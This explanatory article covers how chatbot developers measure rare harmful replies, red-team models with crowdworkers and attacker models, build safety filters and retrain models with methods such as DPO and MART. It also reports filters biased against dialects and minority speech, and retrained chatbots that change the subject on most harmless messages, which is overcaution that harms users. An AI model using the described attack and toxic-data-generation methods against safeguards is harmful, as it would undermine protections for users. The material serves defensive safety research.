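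If a person sends a chatbot 100 messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, that counts as one test by this standard. The rule of three therefore can't be used to infer a low failure rate from a long red-teaming session that finds no failures. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the method is counting each message as a separate test.

Developers don't always publish the figures a reader needs for the calculation. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, for four of 328 prompts, the model gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of such prompts would draw a harmful reply. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate per reply, which matters more to users because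 they receive individual replies.

### Measuring the risk of a single input

Sampling more replies to an input gives a better estimate of its elicitation probability, the chance that any one reply is harmful. Larsen recommends at least three tries per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, three tries matched the majority verdict of 20 tries about 95 per cent of the time. Three tries are enough to learn how the chatbot usually responds, but they would rarely catch a reply that appears once in 1,000 tries.

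Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. They used the plain requests, without any attack method.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
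| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 look equally safe after one try but differ by ten points after 10,000. Some of the increase in measured failures may come from the judge's false alarms, which build up over many tries.

Sampling on this scale is expensive, and it still can't measure a probability much below one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They altered the target's internal calculations to make a less safe version that produces harmful replies more often, sampled from that version, and gave each harmful reply a weight to correct for the change:

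$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples, $h(y_i)$ is 1 if reply $y_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the fraction compares how likely the two versions are to write that reply.

In an invented example, the target gives one harmful reply in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives one in ten. Each harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely from the target than from the unsafe version, so it gets a weight of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. With 500 replies from the target, the tester would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful replies.

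The method works well only if the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the target. If it produces crude insults while the target's rare failures are subtle, the samples will contain few of those failures. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two models and switching to the target partway through a reply. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed chatbot.

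### Forecasting the worst input from the best-scoring ones

Once testers know the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 inputs, they can try to predict the highest one among 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, bases this prediction on how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of inputs grows.

They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

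$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

All logarithms here are natural ones. The score rises with the probability, but it spreads out the very small values.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods. The theory says that the maximum of many random values usually follows one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. Its formula gives the share of values above $\psi$ as

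$$S(\psi) = 1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the position and width of the distribution, and the approximation holds when $\psi$ is large. Taking the logarithm of the right-hand side leaves a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$.

Let $Q$ be the score that only one input in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q)=1/n$. Then

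$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$ turns the score back into a probability. (The paper's own next line has a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) To find $a$ and $b$, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$.

For an example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one tested input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 per cent. The line through these points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-15.58$.

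| How rare the input is | Score $Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

Even the worst of 1,000 test inputs would look fairly harmless on a single try. But among 100,000 inputs from users, the developer should expect one that draws a harmful reply about 13 per cent of the time. A user who sent that input five times would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

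Many weak inputs can also add up. If each user input has its own probability $p_i$ and gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.99 per cent, although no single input looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst single input.

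### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the raw models behind them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

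The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For a developer, a forecast that is too low is the worse mistake because it makes the chatbot seem safe to release. The simpler method probably does badly because ordinary inputs make up most of the data and so determine the shape of its curve.

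The average forecast was still wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the simpler method. If 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands to produce that average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, as one would expect of a method that relies on only ten inputs from each test.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, instead of sampling replies. This takes a single run of the model but ignores every other way of giving the same answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request and searched them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts for the worst input were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and in 75 per cent of cases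 they correctly predicted whether that input would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often chatbots with different written instructions would choose power-seeking or self-protective answers to multiple-choice questions. The method worked there too, although nobody was attacking the chatbots. They did not test it on abuse or hate, but it may well work for toxic text, since the mathematics does not depend on the subject. The shortcut is less likely to carry over, because a chatbot can insult somebody in so many ways that no single sentence could represent them all.

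Angell and colleagues offer some evidence closer to toxic text. Some of their requests were for help with degrading people, and they estimated the chance of any reply that a judge model considered harmful. They had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, then used 30 per cent of the resulting 7,725 inputs to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. The predictions were close. However, this was much easier than predicting the worst of a million new inputs, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, most requests probably had rewordings in both.

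The forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on many test cases from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. When Jones and colleagues tested this, the forecasts identified the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the method outside language models, and also trains the systems to make their worst cases easier to forecast.

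### When users don't write like the testers

Like the rule of three, all these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of input as the testers did. For example, finding no failures in an English test puts no upper limit on how often the chatbot is abusive in Turkish.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues estimated that a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one in eight million chance of drawing a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, they estimated a 28 per cent chance. The first figure is far too small to check by plain sampling, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

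Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people sent to chatbots. On a common similarity measure, where 1 means identical, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 with each other and only 0.06 with the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble those of people trying to cause harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would answer that question.

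Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users differ from testers, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. They suggest drawing test inputs from past conversations or a small trial release. After release, a developer could keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and redraw the line. This would help when people's use of the chatbot changes gradually, but an attacker who finds a completely new approach could still produce an input far worse than the line predicts.

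## How do the findings become filters around the chatbot?

A filter is a separate classifier that checks what the user writes, what the chatbot replies, or both, and blocks or replaces anything it classifies as harmful. Developers can add one without retraining the chatbot and train it on the failures their testers find.

Facebook's AI researchers developed an early version of this in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). They adapted their four-step method from work on secure programming.

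1. Build it: train a classifier to tell offensive messages from safe ones. The first version learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Break it: ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. Fix it: retrain the classifier on those messages together with all the earlier data.
4. Repeat, with workers attacking the new version.

A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries at each, so they could learn from a failed attempt. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds and added nine safe messages for every offensive one.

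In the first round, workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of five against the classifier, although it had done well on Wikipedia comments. They averaged 2.56 after it was repaired once and 1.6 after it was repaired again. The share of messages that got through fell from 74 to 18 per cent.

More training data of any kind might have helped, so the researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. They compared the two resulting classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$ (the share of offensive messages caught):

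$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 out of 100 on held-out attacks, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary offensive messages. About 18 per cent of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with under 3 per cent of the attacks in any round. People who had to get past the classifier used negation and figures of speech instead, such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

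After the repairs, recall on the original Wikipedia comments rose from 82 to 86 per cent, but precision fell from 85 to 71 per cent, so false alarms went from about 15 to 29 per cent of all alarms. Roughly one comment in ten in this test was offensive. In ordinary conversation, where offence is rarer, the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

Workers then continued a conversation between two people, and their score against the best classifier rose again, to 2.89. They could now write messages that were offensive only as replies. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" After another round of retraining, a classifier that read the earlier turns scored 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the last message.

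### Training the filter on the chatbot's own failures

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had people attack the chatbot instead of the classifier. Crowdworkers talked to one of Facebook's chatbots for 14 turns and tried to goad it into an unsafe reply. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe and guessed how many people would object to it, and three other people checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots, which gave the researchers roughly 10,000 offensive replies to learn from.

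Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which taught the researchers little because existing classifiers already caught swearing. The researchers then wrote new instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies, while the workers wrote fewer offensive messages. Workers also did better later in a conversation, probably because they had found that chatbot's weak points.

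The researchers put the trained classifier into a two-stage system that checks the user's message and the chatbot's proposed reply. If it flags either, the user gets a stock apology or a change of subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random. When a user said that old people were gross, the chatbot agreed without the filter, but with it, the system suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

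To compare filters, Xu and colleagues used the same chatbot to continue 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three people judged each reply. They also counted how often each system changed the subject in ordinary chat. Finally, they showed people pairs of ordinary conversations, one with the filter and one without, and asked which partner they would prefer to talk to at length.

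| Filter | Safe replies when provoked | Subject changed in ordinary chat | Preferred to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| Newer classifier, without chatbot failures | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Trained on chatbot failures as well | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Sensitive topics only, such as politics | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Chatbot failures and sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

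The classifier trained on chatbot failures let fewer unsafe replies through than the others and interrupted ordinary conversations less. Only the topic filter on its own made the chatbot significantly less engaging. Most of the improvement seems to come from the attacks in the training data rather than the longer context. A version that read only single messages had an F1 score of 78.3, compared with 80.8 for the full version and about 61 for the classifiers that had not seen the new data.

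The 94.4 per cent figure probably overstates how safe the system is. The test conversations came from the same collection procedure as the training data. The system also gets credit for changing the subject whenever the user is offensive, even if the chatbot would have answered well, and these tests are full of offensive users. Ten of the 180 replies were still unsafe. When a user asked the chatbot for its least favourite country, for example, it said that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the filter let this through.

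### Blocked phrases, new instructions and ending the conversation

Some of the failures found may not need a new classifier. The simplest alternative is a list of phrases that the chatbot may not use. Xu and colleagues tried two such lists on replies to messages from Reddit, a discussion site. The lists reduced the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 10.0 per cent to 9.1 and 7.9 per cent. The reduction was small because the chatbot could still write offensive replies using only permitted words. A list is better suited to a fault with fixed wording, such as the hospital telephone number that DeepMind's chatbot gave out as its own.

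A developer can also change the system prompt, the written instructions that precede every conversation. This takes minutes, but it is unreliable. Prompting Anthropic's models with sample dialogues of a well-behaved assistant did not make them significantly harder to attack, and DeepMind's researchers suspected that their chatbot's prompt had made it more offensive about majority groups. A new prompt therefore needs the same tests as any other repair.

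One offensive reply tends to lead to another, so ending an abusive conversation is a reasonable response. It also stops the user's offensive messages, which matters because chatbots in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9 per cent of safe ones. A gentler option is to discourage the user. In one earlier experiment that Xu and colleagues review, sidestepping the remark and asking for the user's name reduced repeat offences more than confronting or sympathising with the user did. In another, people responded best to an apologetic chatbot, but the experiments differ too much to settle which approach is better.

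None of these responses suits every flagged message. A classifier may flag a message from a user who says they want to hurt themselves, and a chatbot that then ends the conversation or changes the subject has failed badly. Developers need a separate response for such users. Xu and colleagues did not study how a chatbot should reply to them.

### What filtering did to speech by and about minorities

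The main objection to filters is that they also suppress harmless speech, and do so more for some groups than for others. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

They reduced its toxicity in three ways. First, they removed documents from the training data if Perspective API scored their toxicity above a cutoff. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents. Second, they filtered the output by having the model write up to four continuations and using the first that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless, or the best of the four if none passed. Third, they used a classifier to steer the model's internal calculations while it was writing.

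The methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by automatic scores. Given non-toxic sentence openings, the original model had a 44 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. That chance fell to 17 per cent with the strictest training filter, 5 per cent with the output filter and 1 per cent with both.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. They too found the detoxified versions less toxic. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The same problem of false alarms arises whenever toxic text is rare. Many of these mistakes involved the names of groups. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

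To see what the model had lost, the researchers measured its loss, which shows how badly it predicts real text (lower is better). The strictest training filter made the model about as bad at prediction as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and the damage was uneven:

- The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, it did worse on both, but more so on the women.
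- It lost more on text about marginalised ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the original model to predict, and it suffered most.
- It had already predicted tweets in African American English worse than tweets in white-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

A model that predicts a dialect badly is also likely to understand its speakers less well. However, the automatic scores exaggerated the difference in output toxicity between dialects. By these scores, when the researchers used tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a 22 per cent chance of a toxic continuation after African American English and 14 per cent after white-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both, though with only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

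These losses came from filtering the training data, so they don't directly measure the harm done by a filter around a finished chatbot. Loss is also a poor way to detect that harm. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts any text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook. A developer who wants to know whether a filter silences somebody has to count what it blocks.

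Filters pick up these biases partly from the people who label their training data. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) describe a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. They also describe work showing that words such as "gay" become false signals of toxicity when they appear mostly in abusive training examples. When a red team adds attacks on a group to the training data, it therefore has reason to add harmless messages about that group too.

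### How well current filters work

A developer can send text to a commercial moderation service or run a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024, using over five million queries. The table gives the results on two datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. One contains long comments with explicit hate, and the other contains social media posts where the hate is mostly implied. I calculated the costs from the paper's listed prices.

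| Service | Explicit hate: false alarms / missed | Implied hate: false alarms / missed | Cost of a million 500-character texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% | $500 |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% | $2,500 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32.0% / 42.0% | $400 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9.0% / 53.4% | Free |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55.0% | Free |

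A two-stage system checks the user's messages as well as the chatbot's replies, which roughly doubles the bill if both are the same length. The free Perspective API accepted one query a second by default, so checking a million texts would have taken more than 11 days.

The services differ partly in where they set the cutoff. On ToxiGen's machine-written sentences, Perspective API missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones and flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 per cent of the time. A lower cutoff would therefore have caught many more hateful sentences, but also flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on setting the cutoff.

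Changing the cutoff can't fix a service that relies on the wrong words. All five services treated the names of groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, though only 200 of the 400 were hateful. The services also too often flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it) and slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself. All five missed implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

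Guard models are newer, and some can run on a developer's own hardware. Sabadin and colleagues tested three from 2025: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. They compared the models with a word list and an ordinary toxicity classifier, using test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some of the sentences are harmless but resemble hate, for example because they quote it to condemn it, and the others are hateful but contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

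| Filter | English: harmless flagged / hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged / hate missed | Hindi in Latin letters: harmless flagged / hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
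| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

PolyGuard caught nearly all the hateful English sentences but also flagged most of the harmless ones. In Arabic, it flagged more of the harmless sentences and missed more of the hateful ones than in English. Individual native speakers told the two kinds apart with 99 per cent accuracy in English and 86 per cent in Arabic (averaged over the two kinds), so the sentences were not impossibly hard. The word list flagged no Hindi sentences at all because its Hindi entries were in a different script, so its perfect record on the harmless ones is meaningless.

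These rates should not be applied to everyday conversation, because the sentences were chosen to be difficult. The test also didn't quite match the intended use of the guard models, which is to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. The three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that they have an interest in their argument succeeding. Their figures are still useful for comparing languages.

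The training data may explain part of the weakness outside English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the makers of both guard models relied heavily on machine translations of English safety examples. Machine translation covers many languages quickly, but it has the same drawback here as in Turkcell's translated training set. PolyGuard's makers trained it on Arabic and Hindi, but it still did worse in those languages than in English. The researchers ran the two larger models on a single rented graphics processor. They don't report how many messages it could check per second, which a developer would need to know to estimate the cost of filtering a busy chatbot.

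Dialects also remain a problem for filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters around image generators on five non-standard dialects of English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed too many harmful ones in the same dialect.

### Attempts to repair the bias

Researchers have tried to correct the labels, the training data and the training method. When Sap's team told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Others balanced the training data so that the names of groups did not appear mainly in abuse, or trained classifiers with methods meant to stop dialect from affecting their predictions.

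These repairs do not seem to have solved the problem in the products people use. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services years after researchers had proposed the repairs and still found the same faults. They could not see how the companies had trained their systems, so it is unclear whether the repairs failed or the companies never used them.

Larger models have helped more clearly, but not in every language. In English, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each model scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where 50 per cent is chance. Across nine of the eleven languages they tested, the average rose from 65 per cent with the small model to 81 per cent with the larger one. In Arabic the rate rose only from 55 to 59 per cent, and in Hindi it stayed at 54.

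Some fixes to a filter reduce one kind of error but increase another. When the researchers added common words back into their English word list, it missed less hate (46 per cent instead of 61) but flagged more harmless sentences (70 per cent instead of 53). A developer can make either version look better by reporting only one of these figures.

Developers therefore need to measure both errors for each language and dialect, on enough sentences to tell a real difference from chance. If a filter had the same 10 per cent error rate in ten languages and the developer tested 100 sentences in each, the best and worst results would still differ by about nine points on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 sentences per language give an 80 per cent chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

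A preference model that replaces the filter by picking the least harmful of several drafts has the same problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that such models matched human preferences about 4 per cent less often on African American Language than on white mainstream English, and often scored text in the dialect lower.

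## How are the findings used to retrain the chatbot itself?

A filter can block a toxic reply, but the model behind it is still just as likely to write one. Retraining changes the model's parameters to make such replies less likely. Xu and colleagues, who built the two-stage filter, also had practical reasons to retrain the model. A filter needs extra computing power and makes an open-source chatbot harder to share, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can leave the filter out.

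Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again" and the chatbot replies, "Some people are too stupid to be on the road." Developers can turn this failure into training data in several ways.

| Method | What the developers train on |
|---|---|
| Replace the reply | The user's message with a new reply: "That's frustrating. Do you know what went wrong this time?" |
| Compare replies | The message with both replies, the kind one marked as better |
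| Repeat attack and repair | The attacker model learns from the message and writes similar ones, such as "I burnt the dinner again". The chatbot learns from good answers to them |

### Replacing the bad reply with a safe one

Xu and colleagues called their version "baked-in" safety. They ran a classifier over the chatbot's training conversations, and if it flagged either the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one example, somebody says they hate everyone and asks if that is acceptable, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The replacement suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops. The classifier had been trained on testers' earlier attacks, so their findings affected which replies were replaced. The finished chatbot runs without the classifier.

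The flagged examples were not deleted, although that would have been simpler, because a chatbot that never sees hostile messages in training can't learn good replies to them. These models also often copied what the user had just written.

The researchers tested the retrained chatbots on the same 180 provocative conversations they had used to test their filters. They also used an older classifier to check the chatbots' replies to ordinary Reddit messages.

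| Version | Safe replies when provoked | Replies to Reddit flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Retrained with safe replies | 75.6% | 0.9% |
| Trained with safe replies from the start | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Original chatbot, same classifier as a filter | 87.2% | – |

Retraining helped, but using the same classifier as a filter helped more. This is plausible because a filter checks every reply as the chatbot writes it, while a retrained model relies only on what it learned from examples. People who compared ordinary conversations found neither retrained version significantly less engaging than the original.

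The Reddit figures overstate how well the chatbots did. The retrained chatbot changed the subject in reply to 66 per cent of the Reddit messages, and the one trained from the start did so 97 per cent of the time. The classifier flagged only 16.5 per cent of the replies that people on Reddit had written, so the chatbots were probably changing the subject in response to many harmless messages.

### Training on comparisons between replies

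Replacing a reply gives the chatbot a good answer to imitate but makes no use of the bad one. Comparisons use both. The developers first train a preference model on pairs of replies, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot, $\pi$, so that its replies get high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

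where $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score for reply $y$ to message $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training. The KL penalty is the kind that kept DeepMind's attacker close to its starting point. Here it discourages the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

The preference model can score replies to a message even if nobody has compared replies to that message. What it learned from the driving test example can therefore affect how it scores replies about a burnt dinner, and so can any mistakes it picked up. Anthropic used a preference model in this way to train the human-feedback models in its 2022 comparison.

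A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the preference model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_0(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_0(y_-|x)}\right)$$

where $y_+$ is the better reply, $y_-$ is the worse one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the kind reply about the driving test twice as likely as before and the insult a tenth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.55. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

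Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train a version of GPT-2 on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one toxic and one non-toxic. They tested it on 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 is small, old and not a chatbot, but the result is encouraging because the training sentences from Wikipedia are so unlike the test openings.

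### Machine-written toxic examples

Lee and colleagues generated the toxic halves of those pairs by using a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 towards abuse. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,000. So machine-written toxic text can help make at least a small model less toxic.

In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such text on a larger scale and with more control over its content. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles of good behaviour. They reversed the principles so that the revisions made the replies more harmful. They put Llama 3 8B through four rounds of criticism and revision on 30,000 prompts, then trained it further on the results. The harms included prejudice, self-harm, crime and deception.

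A larger Llama model scored the output. On the legal and ethical principle, the average toxicity score rose by 77 per cent to 3.28 out of 5. At first, reinforcement learning made the model repeat a few high-scoring themes, much as DeepMind's attacker had with its invisible questions. The researchers then limited how confident the preference model could become during its own training. This made the text more varied and raised its coherence score from 2.82 to 3.24 out of 5.

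Fang and colleagues have shown that they can make more toxic data, and more readable toxic data, but not that it makes a chatbot safer. They acknowledge not systematically evaluating its effect on safety training, and mention only preliminary experiments in which adding the data caused no obvious problems. A proper test would train two copies of a chatbot, one with the new data and one with the same amount of existing data, and then have people attack both.

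### Attacking and repairing in rounds

Repairing a chatbot changes its weaknesses, so old attacks become less useful. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) therefore updated the attacker along with the target. The Meta team began with a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. People wrote roughly 2,400 attack prompts, some of which the team set aside for testing. Each round went as follows.

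1. The attacker model reads a prompt that worked earlier and writes a similar one.
2. The target answers it.
3. Two scoring models rate the answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. If the answer is unsafe, the prompt becomes training data for the attacker.
5. If the answer scores well on both, it becomes training data for the target.

The target therefore learns from its own best answers to the attacks and is never trained on corrected versions of its worst ones. If it insulted everyone who mentioned a driving test, those messages would give it no good answers to learn from. The researchers partly made up for this in the first round by adding a written safety instruction, which produced more good answers. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt.

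The table gives the violation rate, the share of answers that the safety model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's attack prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

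After two rounds, the target failed on 10 per cent of the fixed prompts but on 32 per cent of the new ones. A developer who tested it only on the fixed prompts would have greatly overestimated its safety. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because the attacker found too few failures for another round. They suggest that people or other attack methods would have to find any further failures.

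The safety model that chose the training data also produced these scores, so the researchers had people judge the replies as well. On held-out prompts from the same collection, people found violations in 17.2 per cent of replies before training and 8.0 per cent afterwards. This was a cut of just over half, compared with 85 per cent by the safety model's scores. The same human judges found violations in 4.2 per cent of replies from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on far more human-written attacks.

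Each attack in MART was a single message. *MTSA* (2025), a separate project on safety training, applies the same idea to conversations of several turns and uses MART as one of its points of comparison.

### Do repairs work on failures that nobody trained on?

A chatbot can learn to be kind to someone who fails a driving test and still insult someone who fails a cookery course. Developers won't discover this if they test it again with the messages they used for training. They need a held-out test with new subjects and new ways of provoking the chatbot, as well as new wording, because users will bring all of these.

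The measured improvement in Xu's baked-in chatbot, which learned its safe replies mostly from ordinary conversations, depended heavily on the test. The share of flagged replies fell by 91 per cent on ordinary Reddit messages, while the share of unsafe replies fell by 46 per cent, from 45.0 to 24.4 per cent, when people were trying to provoke it.

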